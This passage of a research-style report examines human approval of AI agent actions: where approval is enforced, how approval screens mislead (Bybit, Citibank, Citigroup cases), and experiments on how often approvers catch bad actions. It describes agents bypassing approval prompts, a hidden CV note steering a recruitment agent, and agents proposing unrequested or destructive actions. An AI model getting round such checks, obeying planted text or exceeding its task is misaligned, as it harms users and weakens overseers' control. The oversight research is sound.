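In the same researchers' simulations, approval on a separate phone gave the same result as a trusted confirmation box on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing approvals. But the simulated attacker controlled the agent and never the computer's display, so the tests could not show the phone's main advantage. Malware on the computer could change the confirmation box or click it, and the box leaves no signature for an outsider to check.

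### Where published designs enforce approval

Many agent systems enforce approval in the same environment as the agent. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents run under the user's identity and hold the user's token for submitting jobs. This ties every job to a named person and keeps the agent within that person's permissions. The system also asks the user to approve actions that change something. However, an agent that got around the approval prompt would still have a valid token, so the job scheduler would presumably accept its jobs.

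Kodathala and colleagues move enforcement to a gateway on another machine. The gateway stores the proposed action and runs it after approval. An organisation can add one without changing its databases or mail servers, but anyone who takes over the gateway can use the credentials stored there.

Yu and colleagues reduce that risk with encryption. A program called the custodian stores the user's passwords and access tokens in encrypted form, and the user's approval carries a key that the custodian needs to decrypt them. A thief who copies the custodian's storage therefore cannot read them. During an approved operation, the decrypted passwords and tokens are briefly in memory, and only special hardware can protect them there.

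Schrock prefers to put the final check in the system that carries out the action. A bank's payment system, for example, would verify the approver's signature before releasing the money, so a compromised gateway could not make an unapproved payment. Schrock classes checks that run only in intermediate software as a weaker form of compliance. Checking in the final system would be difficult to adopt, because the retailer's database has no built-in way to verify these approvals. Schrock's proposal is an Internet-Draft and may still change.

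| Design | What holds the credential | What stops an unapproved action | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thareja and colleagues | The agent's environment | An approval prompt in that environment | An agent that bypasses the prompt |
| Kodathala and colleagues | The gateway | The gateway's signature check | Control of the gateway |
| Yu and colleagues | The custodian, in encrypted form | A signature check and a missing decryption key | Access to the custodian's memory during use |
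| Schrock, in the strongest form | The target system needs a signature as well as a credential | The target's own signature check | Control of the target system or of the directory of approvers' keys |

For database deletions, the retailer's practical choice is a gateway and a separate executor. For payments, it should use a bank that checks approvals itself, if it can find one, because it can rarely recover a payment but can restore a deleted table from a backup.

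The designs also differ in how specific an approval is. In AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, the agent draws up a mandate and obtains the user's signature through a trusted interface. Ordinary fixed code must then validate the mandate, even when an AI agent has the role of validator in the transaction. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, explains that a mandate can begin as "open", with a budget and a list of allowed payment methods. The agent can then choose the purchase while the user is away. The user has approved the limits but may never have seen the item, so an open mandate is more like a standing approval.

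*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving enforcement into the operating system. Before an agent starts, it must declare the files, websites and tools it needs, and the points at which a person must confirm an action. The system gives the agent no way to do anything it did not declare, and a gateway keeps the passwords and keys. This would also cover actions that an approval prompt inside an application might miss. But it is a proposed architecture, and organisations would have to rebuild their agents' tools to use it.

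### The approver's judgement

An action that should never have run can still pass every check in the sequence. Schrock states that a valid receipt does not show that the action was safe or legal. Kodathala and colleagues' threat model excludes cases where a person knowingly approves a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully.

The retailer's original mistake would still get through. The engineer sees the correct table name, row count and backup number, and signs. The refund program only reads from the table, so the table is unchanged when the executor checks it. The executor drops the table she approved, and refunds fail at the end of the quarter. The gateway could also list the programs that had read the table in the past year, but the engineer would still have to notice the refund program and realise that deleting the table would break refunds.

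## Making the approval screen show what will happen

Every line on the retailer's approval screen was correct, but the engineer did not learn that refunds would stop. An approval screen can fail by showing something false, by showing the truth in a form that people misread, or by showing more than anyone will read. Financial firms have suffered well-documented losses from all three, with no AI agent involved.

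### A false display: the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, were moving ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, out of a "cold" wallet. Exchanges keep reserves in these offline wallets and use them to top up internet-connected "hot" wallets. At least three authorised people had to sign before Bybit's cold wallet would release money. Bybit (2025) described the transfer as routine and said it lost more than $1.5 billion.

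The signers worked through the website of Safe{Wallet}, which makes software for wallets with several signers. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said the web address was genuine and all the signers saw the correct destination and transaction data. But they signed a different instruction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written. The attackers then emptied the wallet. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) points out that the signatures were valid and the blockchain worked as designed. Bybit lacked an adequate independent check of the transaction before people approved it.

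Zhou had a second display because he kept his signing key on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that he admitted not fully checking the transaction on that screen.

A full check might not have helped the signer much. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compared how the intended transfer and the substituted instruction would look to a signer. Both consisted largely of long strings of letters and digits. The most important difference was that the "operation" field contained 1 instead of 0, but Bybit had deliberately signed an instruction with a 1 in that field the month before. Some hardware wallets cannot show even these fields, so their owners have to approve data they cannot read, which the industry calls blind signing.

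### A misread display: Citibank and Revlon

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to pay Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them about $900 million, enough to repay everything Revlon still owed on the loan.

The bank's payment software, Flexcube, could not easily pay the interest alone. Staff had to enter a repayment of the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal Citibank account, so that only the interest left the bank. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes the resulting screen, where the user had directed the PRINCIPAL field to an internal account and told the software to overwrite the default instruction. The user also had to select two more fields, FRONT and FUND, to keep the principal inside the bank.

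A US district court found in February 2021 that one person had entered the payment, a second had checked it and a senior manager had approved it, all believing that the PRINCIPAL field was enough. Before the money left, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would be sent out of the bank, but the warning didn't show how much. It looked normal because the interest was supposed to be sent.

The court let the lenders keep about $500 million they had refused to return. An appeals court vacated that judgment on 8 September 2022, according to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022). The appeal concerned who was entitled to the money, not how the software worked.

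Unlike Bybit's signers, Citibank's staff saw accurate information. The screen listed the settings they had chosen, but they had to work out the consequences from memory. All three employees made the same mistake, so the extra approvals did not help. A line reading "Leaving the bank: $900 million" would have contradicted what they expected without requiring them to know what the FRONT and FUND settings meant.

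### Too much to read: Citigroup's trading error

On the morning of 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell shares worth $58 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in its *Final Notice* (2024), describes how the order passed several screens:

1. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.
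2. The trader checked one field, which should have shown the basket's total value. The price data was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.
3. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, without reading the rest.
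4. A final box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

Further automatic controls suspended most of the orders, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. The firm lost $48 million, and two UK regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

Reading all the warnings would have taken almost seven minutes, at ten seconds for each of the 40 screenfuls. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 of the warnings concerned "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override. The other 646 were "soft", and one click dismissed them all. The FCA criticised the firm for letting traders dismiss them without scrolling down. Forcing traders to scroll would have been a weak remedy, because people can scroll without reading.

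Most of the soft warnings appeared because an individual order was worth more than $50 million or was too large compared with the normal trading volume in that share. The pop-up could have listed each of these two causes once, with a count. The most useful warning, about the total size of the basket, showed no figure, only a message that the software could not find the total because market data was missing.

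The trader had already seen a number that looked right, and may have regarded the check as finished before the last click. The volume of warnings does not explain that click, since the final box was short and correctly showed a figure more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

A hard block on the whole basket would have stopped the sale without anyone having to read anything. Citigroup's New York desk first introduced such a limit in 2013, and it was set at $4 billion at the time of the error. The London firm added the same limit eleven days after the error. The retailer should likewise set a maximum payment that no approver can override from the approval screen.

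### Design rules

The three cases suggest the following rules for an approval screen:

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Build the display from the data that the approver signs | False display | The screen reads the stored record of the deletion |
| Use an independent device that interprets the data itself | False display | The engineer's phone turns the record into words |
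| Treat a missing value as missing | False display | "Row count unavailable" appears, and the gateway holds the request |
| Show the exact arguments and the computed effect, not the agent's summary | Misreading, and false claims by the agent | "Pay £60,000 to Harlow Packaging, account ending 4471" |
| State whether and how someone can undo the action | Misreading | "The bank cannot recall this payment after 16:00" |
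| Give context that the agent did not write | Misreading, and false claims by the agent | The user's original instruction appears beside the action |
| Put the main effect first and group warnings by cause | Too much to read | "212 emails go to people outside the company" |

#### Arguments and effects

Surapani and colleagues break a tool call into parts that can serve as a checklist for the approval screen: the people and programs on whose authority it runs, the operation, the target, the arguments, the limits of the permission, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. The screen should not shorten any of these in a way that makes different values look the same. If two supplier accounts have the same name, for example, the approver needs to see the account number.

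The software has to compute what an action will do as well as show its arguments. Seeing the arguments alone would not have helped Citibank's staff, because the fields on their screen were arguments. For a command that deletes rows, the database can run it inside a transaction, count the affected rows and then cancel the transaction. For a payment, the gateway can look up the payee and add the amount to the month's total. For a script, the software can run it on a copy of the files and list the changes, although the script may behave differently on the real machine. If the effect cannot be computed, the screen should show that and the request should wait. Citigroup's software instead substituted −1 for the missing price and let the trader continue.

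Narrow tools make effects much easier to display. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than the exchange needed. A wallet that could only make transfers could have shown each one in plain words, and it could not have replaced its own controlling program. The retailer could replace a tool that runs any database command with separate tools for deleting duplicate rows and archiving a table, each with a short, fixed display.

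#### Signed data and separate devices

Bybit's loss shows why the display must come from the same stored record that the approver's signature covers. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe{Wallet} now rejects a proposal if the signature does not match the transaction sent with it. This check catches one kind of mismatch, but a compromised website could still show the signer false text.

*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) moves the check away from the website. Independent signing systems decode the exact data and compare its effects with what the customer intended. An instruction to replace a wallet's program must go through a separate process and cannot pass as a withdrawal.

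A second device protects against a false display only if it works independently of the first. If the engineer's laptop and phone both load the approval page from the same server, anyone who controls that server can put the same false text on both. Her phone needs its own app that receives the record, turns it into readable text and signs that same record. Rivas and colleagues say hardware wallets with readable displays can protect signers even when an attacker fully controls their laptops, but the standard display format could not decode an instruction nested inside another, as Bybit's was.

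#### Reversibility and context

People already judge requests partly by whether they could recover from a mistake. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 69% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant it other permissions. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. The researchers recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be undone.

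The screen should show who can undo the action, how long they have and what undoing it won't repair, such as a week of missed refunds. The backup system should supply this information, because an agent that mistakes a table in use for an unused one may also be wrong about whether the table has a backup.

In the same survey, 67% of respondents said they were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. An approver can judge this only if they know the task. An engineer who receives a request from a colleague's agent may not have seen the colleague's instruction, so the screen should quote it.

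The approver also needs to know what else influenced the agent, such as a delivery note written by a stranger. Surapani and colleagues separate the history of who gave the agent its authority from the history of what it read. If the agent has read outside text since the user's last instruction, the screen should show the source.

The agent's own explanation can be useful, for instance when the approver suspects a misunderstanding. It belongs at the bottom of the approval screen, labelled as unverified.

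### The retailer's screen, redrawn

Under these rules, the request to delete customers_2019 could look like this:

| Line | What the engineer reads | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete the table customers_2019 from the live database | The record she signs |
| Effect | Removes 40,000 rows. The quarterly refund program reads this table and next runs on 30 June | The database's access log and the job schedule |
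| Undo | An engineer can restore the table from backup 1182 in about 20 minutes. Refunds fail until then | The backup system and the job schedule |
| Instruction | Marketing manager: "Tidy the customer database" | The log of users' instructions |
| Outside text read | None | The gateway's log |
| Agent's explanation, unchecked | "Unused copy of the customer table" | The agent |

The second line contains the fact the engineer lacked, so she no longer has to remember which programs use the table or open the access log herself.

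The accuracy of that line depends on the database's access log. If the database keeps 30 days of access records, the records available for a request made on 14 May will not include a program that last ran on 31 March. Showing "No program uses this table" would then be false, and more dangerous than leaving the line out. The line should read "No program has read this table in the past 30 days". The retailer should keep the log for at least as long as the longest interval between runs of any of its jobs.

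The order of the lines also matters because many people read only part of a request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 34% said they skim them. About 32% said they check the named file, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. These figures are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The retailer should put the action, the target and the worst effect in the first two lines.

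Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the engineer refuses to let the agent drop the table, the agent may propose emptying it instead. A second refusal button could make the gateway block any further deletions from that table during the job.

### Evidence from studies of agents' traces

There is little direct evidence that better displays help. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency wallet users misunderstood raw signature data and wrongly trusted the screens that displayed it. This supports translating such data into plain language, but people may still miss errors in a clear translation.

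The closest studies of AI agents concern traces, the records of an agent's steps and reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operated a web browser, and its ordinary display listed every step, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. A display that took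 its contents from the shop's website would have prevented that mistake.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be correct. The checklist came with a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time per answer |
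|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best, but each display came with different tasks, so its tasks may have been easier. The participants' reasons are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the series of steps, which can be sensible even when one of them contains a false price.

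In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged answers with this display and with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, but the sample was too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

The detailed results are less encouraging than the overall accuracy. The averages reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught 54% either way. The small improvement in accuracy came from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. With the new display, their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

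The design of the new display may partly explain this. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete received a green tick. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. The retailer's proposed screen takes its facts from the database and the backup system instead, which should avoid this error, but the study did not test such a display. Its participants also judged finished answers to questions rather than actions awaiting their approval.

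These results support showing assumptions, which participants valued and sometimes used to find errors. At the retailer, the engineer would know what to check if the screen showed "assumes that a table without recent writes is unused". The results are also a reason to leave out green ticks and other signs of approval, unless a separate system has verified the fact beside each one.

### The cost in reading time

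A more informative display can take longer to read. In the second study, participants took 134 seconds longer per answer with the checklist than with the flowchart, and they consulted the full trace more often. These times include thinking aloud and typing answers, so ordinary approvals would probably be faster.

If the retailer's approvers needed the same extra time, it would need 3.7 more people to handle 100 requests an hour with one approver each, but only about three-quarters of an extra person to handle ten requests an hour with two approvers each. A detailed screen is therefore practical for the retailer's few dangerous actions but not for a tenth of everything its agents do.

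Good links can reduce the time it takes to check an answer. In the third study, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. The difference was smaller across all answers, which took an average of 221 seconds with the new display and 233 with the ordinary one. Even with the new display, a person working without a break could judge only about 16 answers an hour.

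Computing an action's effects in advance saves more time than rearranging the trace, because the approver no longer has to look them up. It works only when the effects are small enough to describe. A six-line screen can cover the deletion of one table, but a script that changes 300 files needs either a long list, which few people will finish, or a summary that may omit the one harmful change. The retailer should have the gateway reject such a script and require the agent to submit its risky steps as separate requests.

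## Do approvers catch bad actions? The experiments

On the redrawn screen, the retailer's engineer can read that the refund program still uses customers_2019, but she could click "allow" anyway. Researchers measure how often people approve things they should refuse by planting bad actions among ordinary ones and counting the refusals. Two such experiments from August 2026 found catch rates of 13.6% and 59.6%.

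### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lower figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

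Only 143 testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, part of the fall could reflect differences between the testers. Repetition cannot explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers who saw the command early in a session approved it.

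Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts requests into safe and unsafe) decides instead of a person. The classifier refused 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that a tester had refused.

The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic gives no false refusal rate from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier. In ordinary use at Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but nobody has reported how many of those blocks were correct. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why auto mode was becoming the default in its own product. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were.

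In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

### Seven unrequested actions in one day

The higher figure comes from Yan, who recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Over one scripted day, the assistant sorted their email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied their travel plans. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them.

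Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The 35 people in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

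The people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They could often tell the two kinds apart, and they spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

| Unrequested action | Refused by people who approved every action | Refused by people who wrote rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 0% |
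| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% | 41% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 52% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 68% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 26% |

The airport call shows how much a catch rate depends on what the researcher counts as bad. Nobody asked for the call, but many people would welcome it, so approving it is hardly a failure of attention. Excluding the call would make the first group's catch rate 68%.

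The second group refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions. With groups of this size, the gap of about six points from the first group could easily be due to chance. Still, cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not visibly improve people's decisions.

#### Why the users' own rules did worse

The third group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Few of their rules decided anything in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". The "ask" rules prompted participants about 199 unrequested actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

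Participants could have chosen "never" for private information without blocking any necessary action, but only ten of the 35 did. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked all participants how the assistant should handle eight sample actions. In the third group, 56 of the later prompts matched a sample that the same person had answered with "never" a few minutes earlier, and participants approved 24 of those prompts.

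The group's approval rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" for private information were not asked about it again, which left the more permissive participants to answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because 31 of the 35 were asked about travel insurance and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 35% of the people who were asked to approve every action. The experiment cannot show why, but having written a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

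Yan also assigned participants to groups at random only at first, and later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. The gap was slightly larger among the randomly assigned participants, at 25 points, so the later recruits did not create it. But only 16 of the randomly assigned participants wrote rules, and the confidence interval for that gap runs from 10 to 40 points.

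### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

The two experiments measured different people doing different jobs:

| | Coding experiment | Assistant experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Main job | Coding, with prompts along the way | Deciding what the assistant may do |
| Wording | Technical commands | Plain sentences, such as "Read your private messages" |
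| Bad actions | One per session, sometimes after more than 50 prompts | Seven of 18 |
| What made them bad | The command was dangerous | The task did not require the action |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% |

An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives some idea of how much the display contributes. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file that it had built from the raw invoices. Four groups of 20 saw different displays:

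| Display | Catch rate | False refusals | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| User's instruction and a full log added | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The catch rate rose by 31 points from the first display to the last, although the requests came from the same set of scenarios. Wording and context could therefore account for much of the 46-point gap between the coding and assistant experiments. The extra caution also led approvers to refuse more legitimate requests.

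The rarity of bad actions probably matters too, but none of these experiments varied it separately. After refusing one bad action, a participant in Yan's study had reason to look for another. Anthropic's testers had no such warning, because each faced only one dangerous command. The researchers who tested the four displays expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend experiments that vary how often violations occur.

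Yan's participants were also unusually well prepared. Five of the eight sample actions they considered beforehand involved an assistant doing something it hadn't been asked to do, including reading private messages and posting in public. The instructions then described their job as making decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". A person who has just thought about those examples and has no other work to do should catch more bad actions than someone trying to finish a program.

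Technical skill is a less convincing explanation, because it should have helped the coding group. It is unclear how much technical skill the testers had. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. Some may not have recognised a dangerous command.

Neither experiment's catch rate is a safe estimate for the retailer's engineer. She would have a plain display, as Yan's participants did, but the bad requests she received would be rare and would interrupt other work, as in Anthropic's experiment.

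### Where checking breaks down

Permission prompts record only a click, so they give little information about why someone missed a bad action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed the checking itself. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that caused the compulsory tests to fail, and in two its code passed those tests but contained a hidden defect.

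Participants could read the code, edit it, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. This is a stricter measure than a catch rate, because they had to repair a defect as well as notice it.

One task was to calculate members' bills from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code did not subtract refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge did not necessarily reveal this error. A test with a £50 charge and a £50 refund would have revealed it, because the bill should be zero and the program would return £50.

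The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, which makes 28.

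Very few people skipped checking. By far the most common failure, in 25 attempts, was to do some extra checking but not check anything relevant. In 23 attempts, participants only reran an existing example or did something similarly general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

This problem is different from inattention and needs a different remedy. Even if the retailer's engineer were urged to be careful, she wouldn't know what to check before a deletion. She would learn that from the line about the refund program on the redrawn screen.

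Success depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. The merging error appeared only if a class started at the exact moment another ended. As with the airport call, an average catch rate depends as much on which bad actions were selected as on the people who judged them.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who uses agents every day is not necessarily a better approver than a colleague who understands the system the agent is changing.

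Participants also improved, from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three programs had performed. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it was relevant and they recognised more of the defects. They may have learned from the results how to check, or only that the tasks contained traps. One participant recalled thinking that "there might be a trap in the questions".

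A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a task with failing tests, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the effect is uncertain.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Experiments have not yet shown whether supervising an agent is harder than doing the same task alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 16 websites built for the study. Each website contained one dark pattern, a design that pushes users into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Twenty-two participants each completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight, without knowing that the study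 was about manipulation.

The supervision was partly simulated, because participants watched a recording of Operator at work. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task as disagreement. They could pause the video to imitate the agent's requests for confirmation.

Averaged across the 16 websites, participants avoided the manipulation 85% of the time when supervising and 72% when working alone. The rate was higher with supervision on ten websites, the same on four and lower on two.

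Much of this advantage may belong to Operator. In an earlier phase of the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations without help, so a supervisor who simply let the recording play would usually have got a good result on those websites. On the other five it stopped to ask the user, which makes them a better test of the person:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
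|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure of data | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration presented as compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

Across these five, participants avoided 54% of the manipulations when supervising and 33% when working alone. Each percentage comes from about a dozen people or fewer, so one person can change it by around ten points. The averages support a modest benefit from supervision, but the individual rows are too uncertain to rank.

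Participants often did well without recognising the manipulation. They stopped tasks when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. That protects the user but may stop legitimate work, and Tang and colleagues did not measure false refusals. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks when supervising, compared with 59% when not supervising.

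Several participants said they had looked only at whatever the agent selected. One said the agent had clicked on a product and added, "I did not even see other ones." The researchers call this attentional tunnelling. At the retailer, the agent's request would draw the engineer's attention to customers_2019 and away from the programs that depend on it.

Eight participants also said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and sometimes missed an action as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess the agent's reasons. Working out what the agent was doing left participants less time to examine the website.

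### Confidence and detection

The experiments give little evidence that approvers know when they are unsure and should ask a colleague. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence that each program met all its requirements. They gave a rating of four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) where a hidden defect remained. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, and it barely fell after they saw their earlier mistakes.

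Other experiments with programmers found a similar gap. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a program should do. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall, which is another reason not to rely on the agent's own account of an action.

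*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an agent is working against them. Its 303 participants did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV made a recruitment agent favour that applicant. Beforehand, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% later reported something unusual, even though the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing.

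Stronger warnings did better, with the figure at 20% for a reminder beside every answer and 25% for an alert that interrupted the work. These differences are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups. The experiment measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they approved an action. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and assume the process behind it is sound.

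A better display can raise confidence without improving detection, as the checklist tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did. In the comparison of four approval displays, however, the groups given more information had confidence ratings that matched their accuracy more closely. Overconfidence therefore depends partly on the display's design, although each of those groups had only 20 people.

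People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked indicated whether they had caught a defect somewhat better than their confidence did. In the hidden-defect study, sixteen participants fixed one defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher on the five-point scale for the one they fixed. The ratings could not be used to compare one person with another, because people used the scale differently.

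Attempts in which participants recognised the defect lasted 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so a minimum reading time would not necessarily produce the same improvement in detection. The retailer should not let an approver skip a check because she feels sure. Asking her to record what she checked would be more useful than asking how confident she is.

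### Testers and people guarding real systems

Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer about to erase her own work might read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low an estimate for real systems. One participant in the hidden-defect study said "these tasks felt low stakes" and so deserved less effort. The software practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues also said they monitor an agent more closely when a task feels risky.

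What people say about their own vigilance is weak evidence, though, because their confidence predicted detection so poorly. Li and colleagues found that participants noticed more attacks in the scenarios they considered more serious, but they still noticed only 7.3% in the medical scenario, which they rated the most serious. The danger to patients was imaginary, so people might behave differently when the harm is real.

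Other features of the experiments probably made people more careful than usual. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and they had no customers waiting. Every session also included a dangerous command, while a real approver might go months without seeing one. The lack of personal stakes probably had the opposite effect, and no experiment has measured which effect is larger.

Anthropic has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions in auto mode, 2.4% did.

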